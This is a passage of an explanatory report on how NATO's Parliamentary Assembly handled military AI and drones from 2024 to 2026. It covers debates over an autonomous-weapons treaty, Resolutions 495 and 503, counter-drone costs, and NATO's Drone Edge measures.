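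France and Germany take a middle position. They support banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control or cannot comply with humanitarian law, and regulating other autonomous weapons. In 2017, however, they proposed a political declaration rather than a treaty as the next step. Belgium and Norway have been readier to support binding rules. Canada's government also once favoured a ban. In 2019 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed his foreign minister, Champagne, to work for one. Champagne addressed the committee in Montréal five years later.

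Supporters of a treaty doubt that existing law is enough. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe warns that an autonomous weapon might not distinguish an armed soldier from a civilian with a harmless object, and that without enough human oversight it may be unclear who is accountable. Humanitarian law is addressed to people, and supporters argue that a commander cannot apply it properly without knowing what the weapon will attack. Opponents reply that using such an unpredictable weapon would already be illegal. The two sides might therefore forbid many of the same weapons, but they disagree about whether a general duty is clear enough or states need a specific rule on how much human control is required.

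A UN expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has met since 2017, but states have not agreed on what an autonomous weapon is or how much human control to require, according to *The Integration Of AI-Empowered Autonomous Weapon Systems In European Defence*. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a result. In 2023 it received a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and report by the convention's review conference in 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding. The UN secretary general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

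A month after the Assembly adopted Resolution 495, the UN General Assembly called the expert group's work "ongoing and valuable" and welcomed its progress. By September 2025, 42 countries thought the group's draft was good enough to start negotiations. That November, 156 countries voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution to move the work forward, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The vote showed broad support for rules, but a binding text has little chance in a forum where either of those two countries can block it.

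The review conference was scheduled for 16–20 November 2026 in Geneva. No source found for this report covers its outcome, and there is still no treaty on autonomous weapons. Countries that want one could negotiate it outside the consensus process, as others did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would be quicker, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away.

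### China and the Seoul blueprint

The resolution also records that China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint on responsible military AI. The voluntary blueprint came out of a summit that South Korea hosted in September 2024, and about 60 countries supported it. It sets out how states should apply international law to military AI, keep people responsible and involved, and test systems. It also refers to human control over nuclear weapons, including the steps that inform a decision to use them.

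Limits on military AI might bind only democracies, as Jean-Christophe Lagarde suggested to the committee in 2019. The blueprint is weak evidence for this because it binds no one. The ban on anti-personnel mines is a better example. Most Allies joined it, but Russia, China and the United States never did. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all decided in 2025 to leave the treaty after Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Their governments had concluded that a limit their main adversary ignored was making them less safe.

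The other inference is that shared norms are worth building even without China. Allies need some of them for their own purposes. For example, a Dutch officer who receives a target from another country's AI system has to know how that country tested the system. Norms can also influence the many countries that import weapons rather than develop their own.

China's position has also varied. It endorsed a more general call to action at the series' first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and accepted human control of nuclear decisions in its agreement with Biden two months after Seoul. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, for instance as weapons that nobody can stop once launched, that the ban would affect few systems any army is likely to want.

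The next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, made it harder to present this as a division between democracies and China. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China both refused.

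## 2025 and 2026: drones, Resolution 503 and the latest sessions

In 2025 the committee moved from AI to drones. Sven Clement presented the new report as acting rapporteur, probably because Joe Weingarten, who had written the sub-committee's previous two reports, had left the German parliament after the February election. The committee discussed a draft in Dayton, Ohio, in May and adopted the final version, *Mastering the Future of Uncrewed Warfare*, in Ljubljana on 12 October.

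### Clement's report on uncrewed warfare

Clement's main evidence came from Ukraine. According to the Bundestag's *Frühjahrstagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2025), Clement told the committee in Dayton that uncrewed systems in the air, on land and at sea were already shaping wars, above all the war in Ukraine. Clement also mentioned Iran and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Bundestag's *71. Jahrestagung der Parlamentarischen Versammlung der NATO* (2026) records that by October the report also covered conflicts in Africa and South Asia.

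Figures from outside the committee give an idea of the scale. The KSE Institute (2025), a research centre in Kyiv, estimated that drones engaged 80–85% of frontline targets in Ukraine by 2025 and made at least 215,000 strikes that summer alone. (To engage a target is to attack it, which does not always mean destroying it.)

Clement, quoted by the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, argued that drones let forces without expensive conventional equipment "inflict damage on conventionally more superior opponents". This mostly disadvantages NATO, which is usually the conventionally superior side.

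Clement also wanted NATO to account for the speed of drone development in its defence planning. In Ukraine, each side keeps adapting to the other's improvements. When one army jams the radio signal that controls a drone, the other switches frequency or steers the drone through a long optical fibre, which cannot be jammed, and the first army must find another way to stop it. A London School of Economics paper on drone training (LSE, 2026) gave six months as the time before a new uncrewed system becomes vulnerable to countermeasures. Tanks and artillery stay useful for decades, but a ministry that buys drones the way it buys tanks may receive them after countermeasures have made them ineffective.

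Underwater drones are developing much more slowly. Gregory Falco of Cornell University told the committee in Dayton that drones able to monitor undersea cables were five to seven years from service. That is slightly later than James Henry Bergeron of NATO's maritime command had predicted in 2019.

The full text of Clement's report does not seem to be public, but two parliaments recorded its main points. The Dutch parliament's account, *Verslag van de jaarvergadering 2025 te Ljubljana* (Staten-Generaal, 2026), mentions five recommendations meant to secure interoperability, adaptability, ethical standards and cooperation between defence industries. The resolution Clement drafted alongside the report is much more specific.

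### Resolution 503 and the cost of shooting down drones

The full Assembly adopted Resolution 503, *Preparing NATO for the Future of Uncrewed Warfare*, on 13 October 2025. The committee had passed it unanimously the day before, with some amendments. The US delegation could not travel to the session in Ljubljana because of the government shutdown. The Bundestag nevertheless lists US delegate Mike Turner as asking for additions on industrial cooperation, so Turner presumably sent them in writing. Turhan Comez of Türkiye wanted the resolution's security aims to be more precise.

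In the fourth recital, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly compares drone attacks to "a form of financial and industrial denial-of-service attack". In computing, such an attack floods a website with so many requests that it stops working. Cheap drones can strain air defences in a similar way. A Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars, while most estimates put the cost of the long-range drones Russia launches at Ukraine in the tens of thousands. A defender who fires a Patriot at one of these drones may therefore spend about a hundred times as much as the attacker.

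In July 2026 NATO announced that Allies would invest over $40 billion in counter-drone capabilities over five years, or about $8 billion a year. The KSE Institute put Ukraine's production capacity at 10 million drones a year. If an enemy built and launched that many, $8 billion would come to about $800 per drone, less than the price of any guided missile now in service.

This calculation exaggerates the danger in some ways. Most of those 10 million would be small drones that cannot fly far beyond the front line, and part of the $40 billion will presumably be spent on reusable radars, jammers and guns. The calculation also leaves out the value of what a drone might destroy. It makes sense to spend $4 million to save a power station that would cost $100 million to rebuild.

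The "industrial" half of the Assembly's comparison is harder to answer, because even a rich defender runs out of interceptors if the attacker builds drones faster than factories can replace the ones it fires. Bergeron made a similar case in Ljubljana, where he pointed out the gap between cheap uncrewed systems and expensive defences and called for cheaper countermeasures, some of them based on AI.

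In Resolution 503, the Assembly responds mostly by calling for faster production closer to the front. It praises Ukraine for an online marketplace where soldiers can order the military technology they need, and it wants Allied soldiers to deal directly with the people who develop and build their drones. It also wants 3D printers near the front, so that units can make parts without waiting for a delivery. 3D printing, the subject of Clement's 2023 report for the committee, is good for frames and brackets but cannot produce the chips, motors or batteries a drone also needs, so it would do little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

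The Assembly also asks for joint standards for using uncrewed systems with older equipment, and for these systems to be included in all Allied exercises. It wants drones to be compatible with civilian air traffic in peacetime, and national purchases to fit the NATO Defence Planning Process, through which Allies agree on the forces each will provide.

These two sets of requests are in tension. The planning process runs in four-year cycles, but by LSE's estimate a drone could become vulnerable within six months. And if each brigade orders whatever suits it, an alliance of 32 countries could end up with hundreds of models that share no batteries, radios or spare parts. One option, which the resolution neither requires nor rules out, is to standardise the connections between systems, such as data formats and control links, and let the drones themselves change.

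### What changed between the two resolutions

Clement modelled Resolution 503 on Resolution 495, the previous year's text on AI. The opening recitals are nearly the same, with "uncrewed systems" in place of AI, and several requests follow the earlier wording closely. The table compares the two texts.

| Subject | Resolution 495 (2024) | Resolution 503 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Technological edge | Joint efforts on AI, with attention to operational, ethical and legal challenges | The same for uncrewed systems, with civilian oversight added to the challenges |
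| Joint standards | To deal with mismatched data and gaps between systems | To combine uncrewed and older systems, with practice in all exercises |
| Governance | Should keep pace with technology | Identical wording |
| Innovation | Use of commercial AI, with risk assessments | Rapid production, direct contact between soldiers and developers, 3D printing |
| Partners | Dialogue with the EU and others, especially on ethical standards | Fewer trade barriers among Allies and industrial cooperation with partners like Ukraine |
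| Defence planning | No specific request | National purchases should fit NATO's planning process |
| Smaller Allies | A minimum level of AI for all, and a role for smaller Allies in setting standards | Not mentioned |
| Public trust | Governments should explain military AI to citizens | Not mentioned |
| NATO's AI principles | Reaffirmed | Not mentioned |
| International rules | A convention on AI in autonomous weapons, and universal norms | A caution that haste must not override international law |
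| Nuclear weapons | Human control over their use | Not mentioned |
| China | Named as a rival that may ignore shared norms | Not mentioned |

The one request that Clement reused word for word is for a common framework across NATO and its members, "enabling governance to keep pace with technical developments and innovation". It may have been reusable because it is general enough to fit almost any technology.

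The addition of civilian oversight is a modest change. In 2024 the Assembly had already noted in a recital that rapid innovation made civilian oversight harder, and had asked for civilians to take part in ethical oversight. In 2025 it moved oversight into the first request, but only as one of the challenges that governments should bear in mind. Resolution 503 contains no request to set up or strengthen any oversight body.

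Resolution 503 does not mention AI. Its nearest reference is to "autonomy", in a recital about DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. The omission is surprising because software that can finish an attack without a pilot is one of the main ways to counter jamming.

The narrower subject is part of the explanation. According to the Bundestag, Clement asked in Dayton for a legal and ethical framework in line with the earlier work on AI. This suggests that Clement saw the AI texts as still valid and did not want to repeat them. A resolution on drones also has no obvious need for a paragraph on nuclear weapons. But this explanation is less convincing for the convention, since a drone that picks its own targets is both an uncrewed system and a lethal autonomous weapons system under the usual definitions.

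The committee was aware of the connection between drones and autonomy. At the Dayton meeting, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that people still steered many of the drones in Ukraine by hand and that drone warfare would become much more automated. In Ljubljana, Bergeron said that uncrewed and autonomous systems raised new questions about command, control and accountability.

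The war explains much of what Clement added, such as the marketplace and the cooperation with Ukraine's industry. Russian drones had also begun to enter Allied airspace more often, and Clement cited these violations in Ljubljana as proof that the subject was urgent, according to the Staten-Generaal. But Russia's invasion was already in its third year when the Assembly called for a convention in 2024, so the war alone cannot explain why the call disappeared.

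The debates offer no evidence of a change of view, though one is possible. Neither the German nor the Dutch record shows a delegate arguing against a convention or asking for one. Clement drafted both resolutions, and the committee passed both unanimously. US pressure in the room is an unlikely reason because the US delegation was absent. However, the records are short summaries that do not reproduce the amendments, so they could leave out a disagreement over wording.

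Clement probably treated AI as a subject the committee had already covered and focused on what Ukraine had shown about drones. Resolution 495 still stands, since nothing in the later text withdraws it, but governments that read only Resolution 503 would find a lot about getting drones to soldiers quickly and very little about who decides when a drone attacks.

### The committee's work in 2026

The committee planned three reports for 2026, and the outlines that the NATO Parliamentary Assembly published do not mention AI in any of them.

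The special report, by Zan Mahnic of Slovenia, continues directly from Resolution 503. It covers directed energy weapons, which damage a target with a beam of energy instead of a missile or shell. A laser heats a drone until part of it fails, while a microwave weapon disrupts its electronics. Mahnic's outline describes the present situation as "cheap to attack and expensive to defend" and calls it unsustainable in the long run. Directed energy weapons would remove most of this cost gap, because a shot can cost little more than the electricity it uses. The report is meant especially for Allies that may not be developing such weapons themselves.

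Directed energy weapons have their own limits. Fog, rain and smoke weaken a laser, and it has to stay on one drone for several seconds before moving to the next. Microwaves can hit several drones at once, but usually only at short range. Both types of weapon are expensive to buy, even if each shot is cheap, so a country that faces few drones might never recover the cost.

Defence against drones could involve AI, although the outline does not mention it. When many drones arrive within a minute, a person may not have time to approve each shot, and the operator would have to let software choose the order of targets. The same issue arose decades ago with the Phalanx gun. It is less troubling when the targets are drones, because nobody is aboard, but a defensive system can still mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone.

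Clement's 2026 report for the sub-committee covers a funding problem known as the "valley of death". Many start-ups run out of money after they have built a prototype but before they have steady sales or a long-term government contract. Clement had raised the same problem in Ljubljana with Steen Søndergaard, NATO's chief scientist, who recommended more tolerance of risk, faster procurement and more flexible funding. Leona Alleslev had proposed much the same to the committee in 2020.

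The general report, by Thordis Kolbrun Reykfjord Gylfadottir of Iceland, is about research security, or how to keep useful knowledge from reaching hostile armed forces. Gylfadottir is particularly concerned that research in Allied countries could help China's defence industry while China supports Russia's war. Nusrat Ghani's 2022 draft dealt with similar issues. The outline does not single out AI research, although it would be an obvious example.

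The sub-committee's joint visit to Estonia and Finland most likely took place in spring 2026. Delegates met both countries' defence ministers and saw Estonia's volunteer Defence League and a Finnish naval base. They also visited the telecoms company Nokia, the satellite company ICEYE and the Finnish research centre VTT, and watched Locked Shields, a large cyber defence exercise. In its account of the trip, the Assembly praised both countries for adopting new technology quickly but did not mention AI.

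The spring session took place in Vilnius from 29 May to 1 June. Under the usual procedure, members would have discussed the three drafts there, but no record of the committee's debate has been found.

The annual session followed in Berlin from 20 to 23 November. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, spoke to delegates on the last day (NATO, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *Rutte stresses NATO progress in Parliamentary Assembly speech* (2026), he reminded them that "the power of the purse is the purview of parliaments" and listed defence investment, industrial production, support for Ukraine and resilience as NATO's priorities. The headline of Euronews' *Berlin* (2026) was about the delegates' call for Europe to rearm.

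No report or resolution that the committee adopted in Berlin appears to be public yet, so it is unclear whether any of them deals with AI. The three outlines suggest that AI was at most a side issue in the reports, but final reports often cover more than their outlines.

### NATO's counter-drone measures

NATO took several steps in 2026 that resemble the requests in Resolution 503. The largest is Drone Edge, which Allies launched in Ankara in July. Besides the $40 billion for counter-drone capabilities, Allies promised to train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027 and to set up a marketplace for counter-drone technology. NATO opened the marketplace on 5 November to speed up purchases (NATO, 2026).

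The investment matches the Assembly's concern about cheap drones and costly interceptors, although NATO did not say in its short statement how much will go to cheaper defences. The marketplace resembles the Ukrainian one that the Assembly had praised. The important difference may be who orders the equipment. Ukrainian soldiers can choose it themselves, but it is unclear whether soldiers in Allied armies can do so through NATO's version.

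Cooperation with Ukraine also matches the Assembly's requests, which had included using partnerships with countries like Ukraine for industrial cooperation. NATO held a forum for defence innovators in Vilnius on 1–2 June 2026 (NATO, 2026), as the Assembly's session there was ending. Lithuania's defence ministry co-hosted the forum with Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform. The Assembly had not asked for the increase in operator training, though more training fits its request for more exercises.

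The match is much weaker on law and oversight. NATO's Drone Edge statement covers production, purchasing and training, but not civilian oversight, ethical guidelines or international law. NATO has other policies on those subjects, including its AI principles, so the omission does not mean that Allies have dropped them.

None of this shows that the Assembly influenced NATO. Russian drones over Allied territory gave governments a strong reason to act anyway, and the Assembly was far from alone in its requests. French senators had recommended cheap, disposable drones and quicker procurement a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion, according to the French Senate's *The Drone War*. In several of its requests, the Assembly asked Allies to "continue" work already under way.

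In Dayton, Vincent Blondel, the committee's chair, asked directly about the Assembly's influence. Mircea Geoană, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, answered that decision-makers at NATO read the Assembly's reports and resolutions attentively because they reflect political currents in member countries. Geoană was speaking to the people who write these texts and had some reason to be polite. His answer is still useful evidence that people at NATO read them, but he named no decision that the texts had changed.
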